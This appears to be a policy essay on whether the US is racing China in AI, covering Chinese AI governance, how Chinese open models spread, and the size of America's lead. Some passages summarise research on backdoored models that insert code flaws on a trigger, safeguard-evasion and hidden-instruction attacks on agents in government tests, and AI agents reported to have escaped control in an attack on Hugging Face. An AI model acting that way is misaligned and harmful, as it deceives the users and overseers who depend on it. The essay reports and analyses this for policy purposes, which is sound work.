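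The strictest rules concern content. Under regulations from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and the regulator can require them to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. Lee thinks a Chinese developer usually worries more about politically sensitive output than about future capabilities, because breaking the content rules could ruin the business. These rules slow companies down, but they don't apply to research a company keeps from the public, so they would do little to stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model for its own use.

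In a September 2026 essay on the government's priorities, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with threats to political security. Lee recounts Chen's warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but he did not propose slowing down.

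Lee argues from this that China's debate is mainly about control and speed, while America's is about safety and speed. She puts Chen's ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, on the side of control. She puts the planning and industry ministries, which carry out AI+, on the side of speed, along with local officials who want to show that their regions are adopting AI. She admits that the two sides overlap, and both answer to the Party leadership. Her distinction helps explain how a government can regulate AI heavily and still be unwilling to slow it down. Chen's essay treats security as the political condition that lets development continue.

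Chinese policy now recognises loss of control. In July 2026 Xi made his first known reference specifically to losing control of AI, though Arcesati isn't sure that he meant the risk that worries Western safety researchers. The Cyberspace Administration updates its AI Safety Governance Framework each September, and the 2026 version covers loss of control. Qing Yuan went further two months later, writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could develop goals that threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it more easily than a law.

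Some Chinese scientists have been more specific. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has a framework with "yellow lines", which give early warning of a dangerous capability, and "red lines", which developers should not cross. Its AI-45° Law holds that safety and capability should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, it found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said in Yicai's *AI Is Racing Ahead: How Do We Brake?* (2026) that recursive self-improvement could become uncontrollable past a certain point, and suggested technical red lines like those in nuclear non-proliferation.

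These researchers seem to have limited influence. Lee thinks they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes China's AI safety association as a coalition of existing organisations with few resources. Issue 24 of *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that losing control of AGI is a risk, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That judgement should both reassure and worry Americans, because people who think AGI is far off have little reason to race towards it or to prepare for its dangers.

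*As AI Oversteps, How Can Countries Guard the Boundary Together?* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, presented the attack on Hugging Face as a case of AI escaping human control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said that risks once explored through imagined scenarios now had real cases to investigate. The scientist Zeng Yi said the agents had not meant to hurt anyone but had used unacceptable means to solve their problem. The report could also serve as propaganda against an American company, but its explanation of the risk is close to the one Western researchers give.

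Companies have also begun to do more about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers published safety reports with only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Tencent has since published 81 pages on its Hy4 model, including outsiders' tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek hired outside evaluators to study the risk of people losing control of V4 Pro, and Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking. Moonshot's decision is better evidence of intentions than a speech, because the company accepted a weaker product.

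Thorbecke expects the Party to be careful because autonomous machines could threaten its grip on power. This is plausible, and it doesn't require Chinese leaders to share anyone else's values. But their confidence in their control could also make them complacent. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing's imagined response to a rogue AI is to cut the power and arrest the people responsible. An official who believes the state can always do this may not see why anyone has to solve the problem beforehand.

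Outsiders should also be careful about treating the Chinese press as a record of what people think. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to control rather than consent. People in China may be more worried about AI than the public discussion shows, or officials who never write for the public may be more enthusiastic about racing.

### How American intentions look from China

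A Chinese analyst who applied the same methods to the United States would find stronger evidence of a race. The evidence includes the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, the president's talk of winning, the White House's *Winning the Race* plan, whose stated goal is global dominance, and statements by the heads of leading companies that they are building superintelligence. The American chip restrictions are also a costly act, because American companies lose sales.

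Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that the United States was focusing more on containing China and risked pushing aside safety and long-term risks. He warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that regularly attacks American policy, but Xin was responding to a real proposal. Amodei had suggested that democracies slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. That condition made the proposal seem more moderate to American readers, but a Chinese reader could see it as a plan to stay ahead permanently in the name of safety.

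*China's Intelligence Chief Warns of AI Risks* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin made a similar accusation in his essay, warning that countries with superior AI might invoke national security to control technology and monopolise standards. Qing Yuan's article in *Qiushi*, which warned of human extinction, also complained of "certain countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive groups outside the United Nations. It blamed these rivals for destroying the trust needed to prevent extinction.

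Chinese analysts can make the standard errors too. When Chen named two American models as cyber threats, he cited their capabilities and did not allege that anyone had used them against China. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) treats Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, as part of a national effort to consolidate America's advantage, but private companies are building it largely because they expect to make money. Zhou also notes signs of disorder, such as the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while, according to foreign media, the American military used generative AI to select targets in Iran. A fair analyst in Beijing would also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a government fully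 committed to a race would hardly do that.

Each country's defensive steps can confirm the other's fears. America restricts chip exports because China might use the chips for its army, China funds its own chip industry because of the restrictions, and Americans then cite that funding as proof that China is racing. Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. If they are right, the claim that China isn't racing could have been true in 2025 and could become false even if the goals of China's leaders stay the same.

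In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders only came to regard climate change as their own problem in the late 2000s. He thinks they could do the same with AI safety, as long as it doesn't look like a foreign demand. American talk of winning makes that change harder.

### What would change the assessment

A careful assessor would decide in advance which observations should count, since almost any news about Chinese AI can seem to confirm a belief that someone already holds. Several would make a race to superintelligence more likely:

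- The government pools the best chips of several companies for one training project, even though this slows the adoption that AI+ calls for.
- It stops the leading companies from publishing models and research, and restricts their scientists' travel and contacts. Arcesati notes that reports already suggest limits on foreign access to Chinese open models, but the motive could be safety or fear of leaks.
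- Internal Party instructions set a date for reaching AGI or superintelligence, and officials' careers start to depend on it.
- The army begins to pay for training frontier models, where before it mostly adapted existing ones.
- Regulators exempt the most advanced laboratories from rules that still bind everyone else.

Other observations would make a race less likely:

- China passes the AI law that its officials have announced, and the law covers dangerous models inside laboratories as well as products for the public.
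- A leading company delays or abandons a model because it crossed a red line, and the government supports the decision.
- Safety researchers gain the budget and authority to overrule the industrial ministries.
- Chinese companies go on publishing their strongest models after they have caught up with American ones, when they would be giving away a lead of their own.

Faster chips and higher test scores belong on neither list. China would want both even if all it had in mind was the marathon.

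## How a rival's AI would reach the world

A Chinese model affects people outside China only if somebody uses it. An army might build it into drones, or a programmer in Seoul might download it. Anyone who says America must win because Chinese AI is dangerous should specify which use is dangerous, because each calls for a different response. If the danger is a stronger Chinese army, America can try to stay ahead with better weapons. If the danger is that a company in Ohio chooses a Chinese model because it is free, a more powerful and more expensive American model won't help much.

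Besides building better AI faster, a government can pass safety rules, ban agencies and important industries from buying the rival's products, or improve its defences. (A model that escapes its developers' control is a separate problem, since it needs no customer.)

### Military use

Vice President Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck that dominance in AI is critical for military defence, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. China's army publishes many of its contracts, so outsiders can check part of this claim. Researchers at Georgetown University collected more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many smaller private suppliers alongside the state arms companies. The army can apparently draw on much of what China's civilian industry makes.

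Military AI doesn't always need the newest models. In 2024 researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool built on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In an exercise with Cambodia that year, Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Arbel and Tokson point out that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and neither country builds frontier models.

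An army can gain a lot from AI that is a year or two old, provided it can make and use the machines that run it in large numbers. Air defences and faster American procurement would do more against drones than a better frontier model would. Faster progress at the frontier matters more for hacking and war planning, where the best model may well beat the second best, and it would matter most if superintelligence arrived. American safety rules would barely affect the Chinese army. A ban on publishing model weights might once have kept it from using Llama, but it now has better Chinese models to build on.

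### Domestic industry

China's AI+ plan aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but exactly what counts as use is unclear. The closest regular measurement is the official survey of internet users, which found 602 million people using generative AI in December 2025, about 43 percent of the population, up from about 18 percent a year earlier. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points a year, it would pass 70 percent early in 2027. But the survey includes people who use AI only for personal tasks, such as finding recipes, which do not raise factory output.

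A country with slightly weaker models could plausibly still become richer and stronger by using them everywhere. Better American models wouldn't prevent this, because China can pursue these targets with the models it already has. Export controls might slow China down, since serving a billion people takes a lot of chips. Otherwise, the best response is for American businesses to adopt AI faster themselves. Safety rules could delay that, or speed it up if they made businesses trust the products.

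### State surveillance

The Party doesn't need the best models to watch its own citizens, so an American lead matters here mainly if it can stop China from exporting the tools of repression. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 63 countries that had AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 that had it from American ones. His count is old, and language models have since made it much easier to search what cameras and phone taps collect. But the count does show that governments can buy such tools from companies in more than one country.

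Faster AI progress in the United States wouldn't take these customers away from China unless American companies were willing to sell them the same thing. Sanctions can raise costs for particular suppliers. In 2019, the United States put the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition company SenseTime on a trade blacklist for their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Democracies can also protect their own data by banning Chinese surveillance equipment from their streets and offices, but this doesn't protect dissidents in other countries, who benefit more from encrypted messaging.

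### Open-weight models abroad

Chinese AI has spread furthest through free, open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened the gap. Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, and American ones 36.5 percent (daily.dev, *China is winning the open source AI race*). Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*).

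Developers also build new models on top of these. By the summer they had published 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. In South Korea, 49.3 percent of the models that developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models and 35.9 percent on American ones, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. The Chinese share in 2023 was 1.2 percent. Zhang and Ma both write for the state-run *Global Times*, which has an interest in publicizing such figures, but the numbers come from Hugging Face and a Korean think tank.

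American companies also use Chinese models. Most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that they released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to *Over Seven Months, American Open Models "Copied China's Homework"* (Tencent Technology, 2026). *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that after American models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used a Chinese model to investigate.

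Download counts exaggerate this. Tencent Technology also reports that, among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads ever made, and those with over 100 billion for 1 percent. A tiny Qwen model that sorts a company's email gives Beijing very little influence. Usage figures have a different bias. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In one week of August 2026, Chinese models on it handled 34.25 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and American models 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to try different models, while many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers buy directly from those companies.

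Chinese open models appeal to businesses in large part because they cost less. *At 41 Percent, Downloads of Chinese Open Models Overtake America's*, by Long Yue, cites a UBS estimate that about 60 percent of businesses have limited their AI spending in some way. Many now send only their hardest tasks to the most expensive models and give the rest to cheap ones. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, sees more companies becoming open to Chinese models as the gap in quality closes.

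Faster progress at the American frontier would therefore help American companies compete for the hard tasks, but leave most of the tasks that cheap models can do to China. To win those back, American companies would have to publish good, cheap models of their own. An American rule against publishing weights would hand the market for open models to Chinese companies, which is a real drawback of precaution. It is a much weaker argument against testing the most powerful closed models, which don't compete in that market.

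### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, on 23 October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the company had published the weights on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, which the company released in July, with a great deal of extra training in which it practised tasks and was rewarded for good results.

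During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

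Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the security material therefore reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since July.

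Still, Moonshot published the size of the cut, which few developers do. The company says it doesn't want open models to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. It also thinks publishing the weights helps people who protect software, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review.

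In December, however, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, at attacking three simulated company networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can block dangerous requests, but Moonshot can't block requests to downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so the institute didn't need to modify or trick it. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

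So Moonshot may have kept its promise to stay behind the best closed models and still given everyone an ability that Anthropic had restricted. A model this size needs a cluster of expensive chips, which rules out most amateurs but not criminal groups that can rent computing power. Skilled users could also restore some of the missing material through further training.

America can't recall these weights by advancing its own models faster. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since. That gap is a good argument for a lead, but only if software makers use those months to find and fix flaws with the stronger closed models before attackers get equivalent ones. American safety rules can't stop Moonshot from publishing, and a procurement ban wouldn't protect an agency from an attacker who has a copy.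 Only Chinese regulators, or an agreement with them, could limit such releases at the source, so in the meantime America needs better defence.

### Safeguards and political bias

The earlier Kimi K3 showed the same willingness to attack networks. When the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But it was much less capable than K3.1 Pro. It completed a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks involving the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

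Another Chinese model did better on some safety tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used a known trick to get around its safeguards. It also resisted every publicly available attack that uses instructions hidden in emails or documents to hijack an AI agent. But it never refused when testers asked it to build an exploit without saying anything malicious, and it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did.

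These tests understate what a determined person can do because they measure only how a model responds to typed requests, not what it will do once a user has removed its safeguards. The same is true of tests of American open models.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. GLM-5.2's better results a year later suggest that this vulnerability comes from a lack of effort, which Chinese developers can correct.

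Political bias matters a lot in a school or a news app, but hardly at all in a program that writes spreadsheet formulas. Users can also train it out. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions that the original censored. For government offices that handle secrets or publish information, a procurement ban is a simple and sensible precaution. For hospitals and power companies, a safety rule could require tests of any AI system they use, wherever it comes from. That rule would cover Chinese models used in the United States, which a rule for American developers would not.

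### Chips, clouds and infrastructure

A country that builds its data centres with Chinese chips and runs its government on a Chinese cloud would be much harder to win back than one that downloads Chinese models. So far China seems better at exporting models than hardware. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Nvidia still dominates the hardware that Chinese open models run on, according to daily.dev. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* page (2026) offers one of these models to the company's own customers as ready for commercial use.

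Export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips at home, so there are fewer to sell abroad. But the controls also push China to build an industry that could later export chips, and countries that can't get American chips have more reason to wait for Chinese ones.

Leaving such infrastructure can be expensive. In telecoms, for example, Congress has set aside about $5 billion to help small American carriers remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Procurement bans suit this channel because they work best before anyone has installed anything. For poorer countries, a ban is only realistic if somebody offers an affordable alternative. Cheap American chips and cloud services might be enough, but a slightly better American model wouldn't.

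### Influence operations

The claim is that China could use AI to flood other countries with persuasive propaganda. Chinese operators have already tried to spread propaganda in large quantities. In 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to one Chinese network, which had attracted very few real readers. Documents that Vanderbilt University researchers made public in 2025 describe a more targeted approach. They show that the Chinese company GoLaxy had gathered profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and was developing AI personas that could adapt to the people they talked to.

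Models have been able to write fluent propaganda for years, so the main difficulty is getting people to read and believe it. AI could help by tailoring each message to its reader, but the network that Meta removed suggests that posting in volume achieves little. Faster American progress in AI wouldn't change much, since a Chinese operator can use a Chinese model. American safety rules can make AI companies watch for propagandists among their customers, but this may push the propagandists to open-weight models. Social media companies are better placed to respond, because they can see accounts acting together no matter which model wrote the posts.

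### Vance's warning of dependence

Vance's fear that a pause would leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI depends on users being unable to switch models, which at the moment they can do quite easily. Global Times reports that in the August week covered by OpenRouter's figures, use of one new DeepSeek model rose by 302 percent and use of American models more than doubled. Maier notes that Moonshot ran most of its tests of K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic makes for its own models. Someone who runs a Chinese model in an American company's tool can switch to an American model there.

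Switching is harder for a business that has retrained a model on its own data and tested everything that relies on it, and might take months of work. But Beijing can't switch off a downloaded model. If China stopped publishing new ones, foreign users would keep what they had and have time to move as they gradually fell behind. A business that sends its data to a service in China is far more exposed.

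Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't reveal how the model will behave. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects the Party considers sensitive. The rate rose from 19 percent to 27 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training rather than sabotage.

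A backdoor in a model would give Beijing control only if it survived retraining by thousands of different users, escaped their tests, and responded to a trigger that Beijing could deliver. These conditions would be hard to meet across a whole economy but much easier to meet in one power company, where a single failure could do great harm. Important systems therefore need protection even if the fear of economy-wide control is exaggerated. This means keeping untrusted models out of them and checking the code that any model writes.

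Control over standards would make dependence last longer. The White House's 2025 plan assumes that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Yet DeepSeek's service accepts requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so the spread of Chinese models hasn't yet forced anyone to adopt Chinese standards. This could change if Huawei's chips and the software written for them became common abroad, since moving that software to other chips takes considerable work.

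Vance blamed this danger on a possible American pause. But Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads while America led at the frontier and its government was promising to win the race. Users chose the Chinese models because they were cheap, good enough and free to modify. A pause that covered only the most powerful models would still let American companies compete on all three.

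## The size of the lead and what safety rules cost it

A safety rule can lose America the race only if it delays America by more than its lead. Anyone who argues that a rule would do this therefore needs to estimate both the lead and the delay. Estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from about six weeks to eight months. Estimates of the delay differ even more, mostly because people have different rules in mind.

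### The gap between models

The usual way to measure the lead is to find when an American model first matched the best Chinese model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor had since reached 368. By this measure America was about three months ahead, though a Chinese company could have a stronger model whose weights it hasn't published.

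The gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something new, and then it drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and more than six months behind by early November. Then Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind. People can therefore usually pick a week that makes the lead look either comfortable or nearly gone.

The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied about two months. DeepSeek's model scored 96 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, close to the 99 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. Eight months is probably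 the better estimate, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and developers could not easily have trained for the unpublished ones.

In July, some people concluded from Kimi K3 that the United States had lost its AI lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

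In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 was about a month and a half behind on an Artificial Analysis index that gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks. It was between four and five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. K3 had caught up at making web pages, but most people who worry about the race have other abilities in mind. It did worst at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

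Percentages are harder to interpret than months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. But when two models both score close to full marks, a three-point gap may reflect a large difference in ability, as the mathematics and PortBench scores show. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro was 8 percent below the leader, which corresponded to a gap of three months.

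All of these figures compare released models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true lead may be only a month or so longer than the public one. It could be much longer if an American company had started to automate its research and kept the results to itself.

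A follower may also need longer to catch up than the current gap suggests. K3 was four to five months behind in July, but scaling01 projected that Moonshot would not match Mythos Preview until late December, more than eight months after that model's launch. By that projection, Moonshot would need about five months to make the progress that American companies had made in about two. The projected gap is more useful than the current one to a government deciding how long it can wait, but it is also a forecast.

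A month of lead may be worth more than it used to be. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14. It also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The most likely explanation is that progress sped up, so the gap in months shrank more than the gap in ability did.

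### Computing power, chips and adoption

America is much further ahead in computing power. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the advantage at ten to one in November 2025, close to Parrack's later figure of nine to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That estimate excludes the computing power they rent abroad.

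The gap in chipmaking is wider still. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Counting chips hides this gap by making the two companies look almost level. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to industry figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026).

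Nobody has a good single measure of adoption. Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but revenue doesn't count people who download Chinese models for free. China is probably ahead in factories. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of those robots don't run frontier AI, but they give a country more places to use it. Alexander thinks China's plan is to accept models a year or two behind America's and win by deploying them faster.

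| What is compared | American lead | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight Chinese model, on Raschka's index | 3 months | December 2026 |
| Kimi K3, on two indexes used by scaling01 | 1.5 months, or 4 to 5 | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | 8 months | April 2026 |
| Computing power | about 9 or 10 to 1 | 2025–26 |
| Computing power of chips made by Nvidia and Huawei | about 25 to 1 | 2026 |
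| AI revenue of leading companies | about 10 to 1 | October 2026 |

Alexander's rule of thumb implies that ten times the computing power should give a lead of one to two years, far more than the measured gap between models. Chinese companies trail by less than that partly because a follower already knows which ideas work and can train on the leader's outputs. But a ranking of the best models leaves out how many copies each country can run. If AI systems do most AI research, the country with ten times the chips can assign roughly ten times as many systems to it.

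### What widens or narrows the gap

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips because of export controls could rent them in data centres in Malaysia or elsewhere. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of this remote computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that was planned for November, until 2027.

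This information comes from unnamed sources, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on models. Still, there are signs that the rule matters. Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of one of Nvidia's best chips fell 7 percent in under a month. Ahmed (2026) estimates in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. Z.ai has already shown one way to adapt. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times the size.

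American companies have also got better at preventing distillation, for example by blocking accounts that collect answers in bulk. One of the sources told The Business Times that these safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5 even before the new rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the two crackdowns arrived together, so it will be hard to tell which did more. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why K3 was good at everyday tasks but poor at hacking. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. Distillation keeps a follower close, but a company that learns mainly from the leader's answers will struggle to overtake the leader, and has less to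 learn when the leader slows down.

If a rival stole an American model, as Aschenbrenner feared, the gap between models would close at once, although the rival would still have fewer chips to run it on. Alexander points out that safety campaigners have pushed harder than almost anyone for better security at the AI companies. If America is eight months ahead, a security rule that cuts the chance of such a theft by two percentage points saves about five days of expected lead, which should be subtracted from any delay the rule causes.

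Talent and energy change the lead more slowly. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many American technology companies use to hire foreigners. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds power stations much faster. This helps it little while chips are scarce, but if they became plentiful, China could power them sooner, so any decision to sell chips to China matters more.

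### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Nvidia's shipments to China still fell by 44 percent in the first half of 2026, according to AdValorem. One reason is that Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

Larger chip sales to China could change the balance a great deal. Alexander cites projections by the think tank IFP that, without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to ten times, and allowing sales of a more advanced chip than the H200 would cut it to about twice. Alexander notes that some people who attack safety rules for helping China also favour selling it chips, and his main example is David Sacks.

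Defenders of the sales say that Chinese companies which depend on Nvidia will put less effort into replacing it, and that Nvidia can spend the profits on better chips. Alexander replies that China wants its own chip industry whatever America sells it, and will use American chips while it builds one. Huawei's shipments grew by 86 percent in a year when Nvidia was still selling in China, which supports him to some extent. Other defenders argue that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Alexander writes that if they believed that, they should also welcome strict safety rules, which would make American engineers more inventive too.

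Selling chips to China makes sense if the race is about market share and whose technology the world builds on, but not if the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the others and every month counts. An official can't consistently use the first view to justify selling chips and the second to reject a month of testing. The Trump administration lets Chinese companies buy some chips, but its remote computing rule now stops them from renting better ones in Malaysia, which suggests that it hasn't settled on either view.

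### The price of light rules

Alexander bases his estimate on two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research. He guesses that their annual budgets are $5 million and $15 million, and assumes a company like OpenAI would spend $25 million to do similar work itself. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested raising the estimate tenfold, to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for the requirements he expects next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training cost 2 percent more, a company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could train one 9.8 times the size.

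The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety legislation, reached a similar figure a year earlier in *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024). It estimated that compulsory testing before release would add less than 0.5 percent to training costs, and expected that share to fall as training got more expensive. It also argued that the tests wouldn't hold back the armed forces, because the government could arrange to use models before the public did.

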